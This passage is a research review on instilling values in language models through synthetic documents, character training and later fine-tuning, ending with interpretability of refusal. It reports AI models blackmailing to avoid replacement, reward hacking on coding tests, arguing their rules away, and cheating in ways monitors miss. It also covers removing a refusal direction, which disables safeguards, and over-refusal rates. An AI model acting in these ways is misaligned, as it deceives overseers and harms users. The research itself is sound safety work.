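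The results on agentic misalignment replicated much better. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, for example, how fear of being replaced can distort judgment. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the spec and then on single-turn chats with written reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies only on the chats, much as in the SFT stage of deliberative alignment. The table gives misalignment rates from Li and colleagues, with Baines and colleagues' measurements of the same released models in parentheses.

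| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Chats with reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Documents, then chats with reasoning | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

The documents made a large difference on Qwen2.5 and a small one on Qwen3. With enough chats (Li and colleagues went up to 80,000), Qwen3 reached nearly zero without any documents, so the documents mainly reduced the number of chats Qwen3 needed.

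Values carry less far when the documents describe them but the fine-tuning examples never show them. Baines and colleagues trained models to assign crews to trading ships under an invented charter. The documents covered all of the charter's rules, but the fine-tuning examples left out two. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank when the documents described the two rules without working through cases. The effect was also fragile in a related test. GLM followed the charter 90% of the time when its fine-tuning examples fitted both the charter and simple profit-seeking, but only 13% of the time when 2% of the examples favored profit.

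### Principles, careful writing or variety

The case for principles rests mainly on the drop from 15% to 3% in Anthropic's experiment, because the safe action was the same in both datasets and only the explanation around it changed. Li and colleagues tested reasons more directly by writing three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons behind them, and the third instead added more detailed rules, matched in length to the reasons. Both additions reduced misalignment, but reasons did more to stop the model from reinterpreting a rule to excuse a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with only the rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with reasons.

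Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between rules with and without reasons, which may be due to the quality of the reasons. Their constitution derived every rule from American interests. For example, it justified the rule against helping people cause serious harm by saying that the world has to trust American AI. Li and colleagues' explanations, by contrast, were about the rules themselves. A reason may help a model apply a rule elsewhere only if it makes sense of the rule, but no experiment has compared good reasons with contrived ones.

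Careful writing may matter at least as much, given what happened when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final rewriting. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which describes similar training on Gemini 3 Flash, also identifies critique and rewriting as probably the most important step. Training on advice-style chats improved behavior in long adversarial conversations and agent tasks unlike the training data. Training on documents helped on most tests, but the documents were much harder to get right. Early versions of the documents taught Gemini to list the desired traits but not to act on them reliably.

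The training objective seems to have mattered less than the text. Google DeepMind found that ordinary DPO mostly lowered the probability of the rejected answers, the same weakness Zhao and colleagues identified in refusal training. A bounded version of DPO was sometimes slightly better than SFT but harder to keep stable, and the team judged it not worth the trouble.

Varied training examples at least help prevent a model from applying a behavior too broadly. In an early attempt to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests, each example looked reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Anthropic's result with unused tools suggests that variety also helps values transfer slightly.

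These explanations are hard to separate because the rewriting step in Anthropic's pipeline both improved the writing and brought the answers closer to the constitution. One way to test them would be to have the same model rewrite the answers twice, once using the constitution and once with instructions only to write well. If training on each version reduced misalignment equally, the principles would explain less of the reduction.

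### What else changes with the character

Training one value can shift others. *Side Effects of Character Training* measured this by scoring versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained on one of eleven characters from Maiya and colleagues' work, against all eleven constitutions. The scores come from *EigenBench* (2025), in which models answer moral dilemmas and judge which of two answers better fits a constitution. Judges that score well on that constitution themselves get more weight. A gain of 400 points on this scale means a tenfold increase in a model's underlying score.

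Training on a character raised the score for that character by an average of 156 points. But the score for "goodness" fell after training on any of the ten other characters, including the loving one. The sarcastic model's score for the malicious character rose by 140 points, more than the 115-point rise for the model trained to be malicious. A system prompt telling the original model to be sarcastic did not have this effect, so the rise came from the training and not simply from a sarcastic tone.

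The measure assumes that models that fit a constitution well are also good judges of it, which is doubtful when the constitution is malicious, the case that matters most. All the results also come from one model, which its developer had already trained to be helpful and harmless. That may explain why it had so little room to become better. The earlier training may also explain a more encouraging result in *Side Effects of Character Training*, where a malicious system prompt barely changed the loving character, while a loving prompt undid most of the malicious character's behavior.

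Other kinds of character training have side effects too. Dhoot and colleagues' risk-averse models all became more inclined toward immediate rewards, which the training was not meant to teach. When Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that forbid helping with serious harm, two of the three models took harmful actions in the agentic misalignment test somewhat more often than the original.

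## Do taught values survive later training that works against them?

Values that a model learns from principles or character training often survive later training on unrelated subjects, at least in part. If the later training rewards the opposite behavior, the model learns that behavior nearly as fully as a model without the values would, but more slowly. It still follows some of the values in its other behavior.

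### Training on unrelated subjects

The Claude models that had learned their constitution from documents kept their lead through RL on harmlessness, and the effects of OpenAI's anti-scheming training weakened only slightly under further capability training. An experiment with a public model and public data tracked constitutional values through two later training stages. Before those stages, researchers midtrained (trained between general pretraining and post-training) several copies of Nemotron-3-Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters, on synthetic documents about 40 values from Anthropic's constitution, mixed evenly with ordinary pretraining data. A control copy got only the ordinary data. All the copies then went through SFT and then fine-tuning on school mathematics.

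On average, the constitutional copies blackmailed 18.5 percentage points less often than the control after midtraining, 18.7 points less after SFT and 17.5 points less after the mathematics training. They also kept an advantage on new safety questions. Right after midtraining, they did better under pressure from a user, when two values conflicted, and in a test of whether they behaved differently when unmonitored, but none of these advantages lasted through SFT. The researchers suggest that the documents taught default behavior, and that resisting pressure demands more of a model. Their SFT run was far smaller than a commercial one, so even the lasting gains might not survive a full pipeline.

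OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports mostly negative results from a test with much heavier post-training. OpenAI started with three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. It trained one on 340 million tokens of text in which an AI faces a temptation and behaves well, and another on the same amount of text in which the AI behaves badly. The third skipped this stage. The texts, which include news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, came from Tice and colleagues, who had found that such documents make models more or less aligned depending on how the AI in them behaves. All three copies then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

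| Evaluation | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios | Good-AI copy best, bad-AI copy worst |
| Seven chat evaluations | Good-AI and bad-AI copies similar on five; both at least as good as the third copy on all seven |
| Agent evaluations | No significant difference on average |

The copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did best on a chat benchmark of concern for human well-being, which is hard to explain if the documents taught values. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment a more salient topic for the model, which may have helped it learn good behavior during RL. Blackmail was the only chat evaluation on which the good-AI copy clearly beat the bad-AI copy, which fits the Nemotron result. But the Nemotron experiment had no copy trained on documents about bad AIs, so it can't show how much of the reduction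 came from the constitution's values and how much from its subject matter.

The dataset's creators replied that the effects did persist through heavy RL on tests that closely resembled the documents, and that the good-AI texts also helped in some of the targeted agent tests. They had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and they expect better data to do more. But they agree that most of the effect seems to come from salience, and that descriptions of good behavior carry over less easily to agents. OpenAI also notes that other kinds of documents, or more than 340 million tokens, might work better.

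The subject of the later training matters too. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) started from a Llama 3.1 8B model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic examples about compassion for animals. The approach comes from *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which tested whether documents teach such values better than question-and-answer pairs. Seawell and colleagues then trained the model on either general helpfulness data or code, and scored its answers on ANIMA, a benchmark of moral reasoning about animals.

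| Later training | After SFT, English questions | After GRPO, all languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 30.3% |

The two columns use different sets of questions. Combining the separate English and non-English scores puts the starting model at roughly 44% on the full set, compared with 26% after helpfulness SFT and 53% after coding SFT. By that estimate, GRPO reduced measured compassion more than SFT did, even on code and with fewer than a third as many examples. The KL account of forgetting would suggest the opposite. But the GRPO runs used reward models trained on general preferences, which may favor answers that leave out moral concerns the user didn't raise. If so, the reward itself worked against compassion.

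The drop after helpfulness SFT may also be partly a drop in general moral reasoning. On English questions from MORU, a benchmark of moral reasoning under uncertainty, the starting model scored 58.0%, the helpfulness model 46.4% and the coding model 71.9%. Seawell and colleagues did not run the same later training on a model without the compassion data, a comparison that would have helped distinguish a loss of compassion from a broader change in how the model answers moral questions.

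### Narrow harmful fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning on one narrow subject can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves on other subjects too. For instance, a model trained on reckless financial advice may start to describe AI as a superior form of consciousness. The harmful examples can change a character-trained model's general behavior even though they don't contradict most of what it has learned.

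*Context Awareness* tests whether character training limits this spread. It uses the eleven characters from Maiya and colleagues' work, plus the original Qwen 2.5 7B as a baseline. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. They asked eight general questions, 50 times each, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the alignment of each answer from 0 to 100. Answers scoring 30 or less counted as critically misaligned.

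The baseline model gave critically misaligned answers 7.0% of the time. The character-trained models did so 4.4% to 6.0% of the time, with the humorous character lowest. Even the character built on a constitution about misalignment did slightly better than the baseline, so the protection did not depend on learning good values. Training on a new constitution lowered the rate to 3.8%. This constitution combined goodness with traits such as treating a training example as a different kind of message from one's own values.

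These differences are small. The drop from 7.0% to 6.0% is 12 answers out of 1,200, which is within sampling error. That all eleven characters beat the baseline is stronger evidence, but they share that one baseline, so a single unlucky training run could make every character look protective. Character training also includes a round of DPO and a round of SFT that the baseline never had. A fairer control would have received the same amount of training with no particular character. Each model was also trained for only one pass over the harmful data. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment appears late, so a model that learned more slowly would look more robust.

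On Llama 3.1 8B, most characters gave strong protection, but the sarcastic one made misalignment much worse. So character training can make a model more fragile, and the same character can have opposite effects on different models.

### A few examples on the other side

Later training can also contain a small amount of data that directly contradicts the taught value. In Baines and colleagues' shipping charter experiment, GLM's charter-following fell from 90% to 13% when 2% of the fine-tuning examples (164 of 8,192) favored profit, despite training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. In the other examples, the charter and simple profit-seeking pick the same crew. In the reverse experiment, a model midtrained to seek profit made the profitable choice 92% of the time, and 46% after fine-tuning with 2% charter examples.

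The 2% is a larger dose than it seems. Consider an ideal learner that is deciding between the two motives. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{profit} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{charter} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{profit})}{P(\text{charter})} \prod_i \frac{P(\text{choice}_i \mid \text{profit})}{P(\text{choice}_i \mid \text{charter})}$$

An example where both motives lead to the same choice multiplies the odds between them by about 1, so even thousands of such examples barely change the odds. Suppose that, where the motives conflict, a profit-seeker would pick the cheaper crew 95% of the time and a charter-follower 5% of the time. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds by 19 in favor of the motive it matches, and five of them outweigh starting odds of a million to one. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian inference, but the same principle applies. In the fine-tuning data, only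 the 164 examples carried much information about which motive to follow.

This also helps explain why adding more documents did not solve the problem. The mix of fine-tuning examples affected behavior more than the number of midtraining tokens did, across three models and up to a billion tokens of midtraining.

In conversation, the models fine-tuned with and without the conflicting examples were almost indistinguishable. They showed about equal knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit at about the same rate, so a developer who only asked about their values would have missed the difference in their choices. The model trained without conflicting examples picked the charter's crew however much more it cost, while the model trained with them did so less and less as the price difference grew.

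Training that never contradicts the charter can also weaken its influence, depending on the method. Baines and colleagues gave a version of Gemma 4 26B the charter documents and then trained it on the ambiguous task with either SFT or GRPO. After SFT, it followed the charter 34 points more often than a control model without the documents. After GRPO without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. This may be because comparing prices is easier than applying a charter with several rules, so a reward for correct answers would favor profit-seeking, which produces them more reliably. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheaper crew.

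### Rewards for breaking the rules

Khursheed and colleagues applied the strongest pressure by rewarding the model for breaking a rule it had learned. Their constitutions for gpt-oss-20b contained five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, prefer certain cheeses, favor America, and avoid serious harm. They used the cheese and America rules to check how well the training had worked, because the original model has neither preference.

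They then trained the models with GRPO on harmful requests, each written both plainly and as a mathematics problem. The reward favored refusing the plain version and answering the mathematics version. On the other prompts in the mix, the reward favored either helpfulness or following the constitution. The table shows the share of 313 new harmful requests, also rewritten as mathematics problems, to which the models gave a seriously harmful answer.

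| Model and reward on the other prompts | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, helpfulness | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained, helpfulness | up to 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Original, constitution | 8% | 67% | not tested |
| Character-trained, constitution | up to 1.4% | 16–32% | 65% |

Character training slowed the learning of harmful behavior, and rewarding adherence to the constitution slowed it further, but neither stopped it. The rate might have kept rising past the 65% in the last row with more training, because it had at least doubled during the second half.

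The delay may have occurred only because the character-trained models rarely gave harmful answers at the start. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, here 16 per group. A model that complies 8% of the time gives at least one harmful answer in 74% of groups, whereas a model that complies 1% of the time does so in only 15%. These figures are only illustrative, because real rates vary between requests and partly helpful answers also earned some reward. This explanation would account for why a model whose constitution left out the harm rule, and which also started below 1%, learned just as slowly, reaching 59% after 60 steps. If so, character training delayed the behavior by making it rare, but did not make the model more resistant once examples of it appeared.

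In a further control, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the rewritten harmful requests with harmless ones, so nothing in the training rewarded harm. The character-trained models still lost their initial improvement, as their harmful rate rose to about 8%, the original model's starting rate.

### Explaining the rule away

After 120 steps, the character-trained models' reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that their rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was only a small one. The same was true of 34% of the original model's harmful answers, and its reasoning often included no justification at all. Such arguments are motivated reasoning, in which a model argues toward a conclusion it is already inclined to reach. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) had reported motivated reasoning in models that were trained with RL toward some behavior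 and then given a constitution against that behavior in their prompt. Khursheed and colleagues' models had instead learned the constitution in training.

The models retained their rules. In about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, the reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or a discussion of whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the original model. Putting the constitution in the prompt lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 trained models tested. Prefilling the reasoning with a reminder of the constitution lowered it in 11 of the 12, compared with a neutral prefill. Most of the damage remained in both cases.

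Neither the wording of the constitution nor the reasons in it made a consistent difference. One version gave only the rules, another added that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Under all three, a harmful request stays harmful however someone phrases it. Under the second, only OpenAI can make exceptions, yet the model trained on it argued for exceptions about as often as the other two. In one setting, where the constitution judge scored only plain requests, that model gave harmful answers 25% to 31% of the time after 60 steps, compared with 45% to 65% for the other two. This advantage did not hold across the other settings, and Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution.

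### Learning to cheat

The other experiment by Khursheed and colleagues targeted the rule against gaming evaluations. They used coding environments where a model can earn the reward by cheating, taken from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. In that earlier work, two larger models learned to cheat reliably, and the tendency partly carried over to other situations. Khursheed and colleagues measured cheating on coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

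On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Mixing in questions about the constitution, which made up about a quarter of each training step, did not reduce the cheating. Some of those questions were about gaming a metric, but they were single-turn chats, while the cheating happened in long coding sessions. On short text tasks unlike the training environments, the character-trained models still cheated only about half as often as the original model.

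Character training may also make the remaining cheating harder to catch. Khursheed and colleagues had three Claude models monitor transcripts for cheating, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. On software engineering tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the original model's. The character-trained models seem to have cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

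In an experiment that Khursheed and colleagues summarize, Colognese and Ward (2026) used SFT to give models characters that favored cheating, opposed it or were neutral. They then applied RL that rewarded cheating. The anti-cheating characters that learned to cheat anyway showed more motivated reasoning, and more of their cheating went unmentioned in the reasoning. Colognese and Ward conclude that character training can reduce reward hacking but can also make it harder to detect. Relying on motivated reasoning as a warning sign is therefore risky. It was easy to see in the experiment with harmful requests, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning has much less to find when the model cheats without mentioning it.

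A model that learns to cheat in RL can become broadly misaligned, perhaps because it associates cheating with being bad in general. Telling the model in its training prompts that cheating is acceptable prevents this broader misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether adding documents with the same message during midtraining would work as well. The documents changed the model's stated views, and it described reward hacking favorably, but it still became strongly misaligned after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer later learning when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when used to override an old one.

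### Why some values last longer than others

The test's similarity to each stage of training helps explain these results. Values held up better when the test resembled the material that had taught them, as in OpenAI's multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, and when it was very different from what the later training rewarded. After RL on harmful requests, for example, the original gpt-oss-20b lied more on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, but the character-trained models barely did. Similarly, training OpenAI's trait-trained model on bad medical advice damaged its medical answers much more than the rest of its behavior.

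Distance explains only part of these results. The cheese preference mostly survived both of Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, but the preference for America often weakened, even when nothing in the later training opposed it and the constitution was still part of the reward. RL on harmful requests also made every model take more harmful actions when it worked as an agent on simulated office tasks, a setting far from mathematics problems.

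A study's conclusion can depend on how long the later training lasts. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, character training looked moderately protective after 60 steps of later training and almost useless after 120. The Nemotron researchers measured durability after a short SFT run, while OpenAI used a pipeline modeled on a commercial one. Some of the disagreement between their results may come from how much training followed the documents. Measuring the value at several points during later training would show whether it levels off or just takes longer to disappear.

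The survival of taught values also depends on how later training conflicts with them. In the shipping experiment, 164 fine-tuning examples favored profit over the charter and none favored the charter. When Baines and colleagues used equal numbers of examples for each side, 10% each, both motives still weakened. Khursheed and colleagues supplied many more counterexamples by rewarding adherence to the constitution on other prompts, but their models could earn both rewards by treating rewritten requests differently from the rest. That separation was artificial, because half of all prompts were rewritten and the training rewarded compliance with every harmful one among them. In ordinary training, accidental rewards for misbehavior would probably be rarer and less clearly marked. This might make the misbehavior harder to learn, but it might also make it harder to separate from the rest of the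 model's behavior, so that less of the character survived elsewhere.

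## How do models trained by different methods refuse on the inside?

Two models can refuse the same requests but compute those refusals differently. If researchers could detect such differences in a model's internals, they might be able to judge how deep its safety is without attacking it. Different training methods do produce different internals. In the one study that compares SFT, SFT with written reasoning and ORPO from the same base models, the reasoning-trained models differ internally from the others in all three model families. So far, though, these differences have predicted robustness poorly, and nobody seems to have made a matched comparison of the internals of models trained by online RL and by imitation.

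### Activations, attention heads and MLP layers

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point along the way are the model's activations. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at the end of a request can reflect what the whole request is about. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately, and it seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Both components add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

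$$\tilde{x}^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x^{(l)}), \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}^{(l)})$$

This running total $x$ is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Since all the components add to the same total, researchers can ask how much each one contributes to a refusal.

### The refusal direction

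Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a refusal signal in the residual stream. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x^{(l)}(t) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x^{(l)}(t)$$

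Here $H$ is the set of harmful prompts and $S$ is the set of harmless ones. If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (2, 0), and only the first number would separate the two kinds of prompt. Arditi and colleagues calculated such a vector for every layer and each token position between the instruction and the answer, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

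Removing this direction from the activations of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, largely stopped them from refusing. Adding it made them refuse even harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Developers had aligned seven of these models by preference optimization and six by fine-tuning, and the intervention worked on both groups. Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent and tested the models on HarmBench. With the default system prompt, the attack success rate was 4% to 23% for three Llama-2 models, which had preference training, and 78% to 84% for three Qwen models, which had only fine-tuning. Without the system prompt, it was 61% to 80% for Llama-2 and 75% to 79% for Qwen. The gap therefore seems to come from how the two families respond to system prompts, so it is weak evidence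 about the effects of preference training.

Later studies found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes one that found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and another that found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately and at different token positions. The second finding fits the fine-tuned models that still recognize harm after they stop refusing. A difference of means therefore only approximates how a model refuses.

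### Testing for a cause

A component can be active during refusals without causing them. Activation patching tests for causation by transplanting activations from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt and a harmless one, then repeats the harmful run with a single component's activations copied from the harmless run. Let $L$ be the logit of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token. The component's effect is

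$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Suppose $L$ is 4 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one. If patching a component lowers $L$ from 4 to 1, the effect is −3/−8, or about 0.38, so the component was supporting the refusal. If patching raises $L$ to 6, the effect is −0.25, so the component was weakening the refusal. An effect of 1 means that patching that component alone makes the model respond as if the prompt were harmless.

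### DPO as a detour

Researchers first used such tools to compare a model before and after preference training in work on toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO to avoid insults and obscenities. They used the fact that an MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

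where $v_i$ is a fixed vector that neuron $i$ adds to the residual stream and $m_i$ is how strongly the current input activates it. In some neurons, $v_i$ makes toxic words more likely.

DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left these vectors almost unchanged. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. The model could still produce toxic text: when Lee and colleagues made seven of those neurons easier to activate, toxicity returned to 0.458 with no loss of fluency. They suspect that the changes are small and spread out because DPO, unlike ORPO, keeps the model close to a reference model.

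*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, found that the detour explains only part of the effect. In four models, the researchers set only the most toxic neurons to the activations that DPO had produced. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, whereas changing the 256 most toxic neurons this way lowered it only to 0.488. The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, about half of which moved toward toxicity and half away from it. Both studies measured rude language in models that only continue a text, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to refusals.

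### Three methods in three model families

Nguyen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of refusals. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: SFT, SFT on answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is safe ("reasoning SFT" below), and ORPO. Starting from base models avoids the earlier safety training that complicates most other comparisons. They left out online RL because its answers and rewards change during training, so an RL model could not have trained on the same data as the others.

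The training data were matched for only two of the three methods. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 safety prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO needs preference pairs, so it was trained on 11,179 prompts that all appear to come from BeaverTails. ORPO therefore used almost three times as many safety examples as SFT, and apparently no ordinary ones.

The table gives ASR on StrongREJECT, across plain and disguised requests, and over-refusal on XSTest.

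| Training | Llama, ASR | Gemma, ASR | Qwen, ASR | Llama, over-refusal | Gemma, over-refusal | Qwen, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 72.1% | 33.3% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 31.0% | 7.4% | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning SFT | 6.7% | 7.9% | 4.3% | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

ORPO also did best on WildJailbreak, with ASRs of 3% to 22%, compared with 35% to 48% for the two kinds of SFT. Its additional safety data could account for some or all of that lead. (A summary table in the paper credits reasoning SFT with the strongest reduction in ASR, which contradicts these results.)

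Nguyen and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each model and measured the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. In every family, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction. In Gemma's late layers, the similarity between SFT and ORPO fell from 0.80 to 0.72, which is still high. In Llama and Qwen, the distance between harmful and harmless activations peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning SFT.

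One possible explanation is that a model that reasons first, unlike the other models, doesn't have to decide to refuse by the end of the prompt. This can't be the full explanation, because the Llama model often refused plainly harmful requests immediately, without reasoning, and its direction still differed from those of the other models.

The directions hardly changed when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, except in Qwen's earlier layers. However, they trained each model only once. Two SFT runs with different random seeds would produce somewhat different directions. Without measuring that variation, it is hard to tell how much of a modest gap, such as the one between SFT and ORPO, comes from the training method.

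### From attention heads to MLP layers

Nguyen and colleagues then used patching to find the components behind the refusals. They patched whole layers first, then tested the MLPs and the most promising attention heads in the five layers with the largest effects. The table shows the highest-ranked component in each model.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention head, layer 30 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 29 |
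| Gemma-2-9B | MLP, layer 40 | MLP, layer 39 | MLP, layer 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP, layer 32 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 32 |

In Llama, the kind of component that most affected refusal depended on the training method. After SFT, an attention head that suppressed refusal had the largest effect (−0.33). The same head had a weaker effect after reasoning SFT (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15). After reasoning SFT, a single MLP supported refusal with an effect of 0.90, while after ORPO the influence was spread over several MLPs.

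This shift from heads to MLPs occurred only in Llama. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods. Even in the ORPO model, one MLP had an effect of 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the strongest head. In Gemma, every tested component supported refusal about equally after SFT or ORPO, with effects of 0.24 to 0.47. The ranking of Gemma's components changed considerably when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, so the layer numbers for the SFT and ORPO models mean little. Reasoning SFT gave Gemma a more uneven pattern, with one MLP at −0.44 and another at 0.25.

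### Does the structure explain which attacks work?

Nguyen and colleagues used StrongREJECT to split the results into seven classes of 60 prompts each: plain requests, four kinds of misleading framing, and two encodings that disguise the text. After SFT, Llama was weakest against framing. Role play succeeded 65% of the time, and demanding a compliant opening worked 56.7% of the time. Gemma's ASR after SFT was also around 50% to 60% for framing attacks. Reasoning SFT reduced these rates to roughly 10% to 20%, and ORPO reduced them to almost zero. Qwen resisted framing better but was vulnerable to the encodings, one of which still succeeded 18.3% of the time after ORPO.

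They argue that models are vulnerable to framing because attention heads are sensitive to wording, and that Qwen resists it because it relies on MLPs. Llama fits this account, because its ASR falls along with the influence of the obstructive head. Gemma doesn't fit, because its SFT and ORPO models have the same flat structure but overall ASRs of 31% and 0%, and attention heads are no more dominant in the weaker SFT model.

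Qwen's profile also predates the safety training. Its base model already had an ASR above 70% on both encodings. Its average over all seven classes was 33.3%, so the average over the other five was at most about 19%. Pretraining may therefore explain why Qwen resists some attacks and not others.

The samples are also small. The 18.3% is 11 successes in 60 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%. Zero successes in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The 11 successes were most of the 16 successful attacks on that model across all seven classes. Nguyen and colleagues call the breakdown by attack class preliminary.

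To test whether Llama's obstructive head has a causal effect, they tried steering it to see if the SFT model became safer. The model repeated the question or a single token, so they could not measure its ASR, and the link between the head and the attacks remains a correlation. Kim and colleagues' observation that harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart inside TARS models is also correlational.

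Nguyen and colleagues tested only distribution shift, not prefilling or later fine-tuning. A refusal that depends on many components might be harder to remove by fine-tuning than one that depends on a single head, but we can't tell from their results.

### A three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from these experiments that safety training faces a trilemma. Refusal should not depend on a few components, making a model safer should not damage its abilities, and developers should be able to correct its safety behavior with small, local edits. None of the three methods achieved all three goals.

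The evidence for the last two conditions comes from steering, in which the researchers added the refusal direction at chosen layers. In Gemma, they steered the reasoning SFT model at the layers where harmful and harmless activations differed most. Its WildJailbreak ASR fell from 36.0% to 17.2%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 43%. In Qwen's SFT model, the same kind of steering reduced ASR from 32.8% to 5.6% but cut MMLU accuracy from 59.0% to 30.0%. In Llama, even moderate steering brought accuracy to between 0% and 4% under all three training methods. Whether safety could be separated from ability therefore depended more on the model family than on the training method.

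The first and third conditions also conflict almost by definition, because if refusal is spread evenly over many components, editing one of them should do little. This happened in Gemma, where steering a single head failed to reduce the ORPO model's over-refusal. Steering whole layers away from refusal lowered it from 31.6% to 20.4%, while ASR on WildJailbreak rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. A developer who accepts edits to whole layers could say this model meets all three conditions reasonably well, apart from its remaining over-refusal.

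These measurements are noisy as well. Qwen's ORPO model scored 49.5% on MMLU in one steering setup and 57.0% in another, even though the steering strength was zero in both. Each steering result comes from one run on 250 jailbreak prompts and 200 MMLU questions.

### Models that reason, and one trained by RL

In a reasoning model, refusal depends on both the activations and the reasoning the model writes before it answers. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Steering the activations reversed 39% of refusals with the original reasoning in place and 70% without it. When the model rewrote its reasoning under steering, the rate was 94%, and the new reasoning kept 48% of that effect after the steering stopped. Written reasoning therefore protects a refusal against tampering with activations, but it can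 also preserve the effects of that tampering.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) come closest to comparing imitation and RL in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* They studied three distilled models and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with RL and deliberative alignment. For both the distilled Llama and gpt-oss-20b, they selected 32 prompts on which the outcome varied with the reasoning. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from that point.

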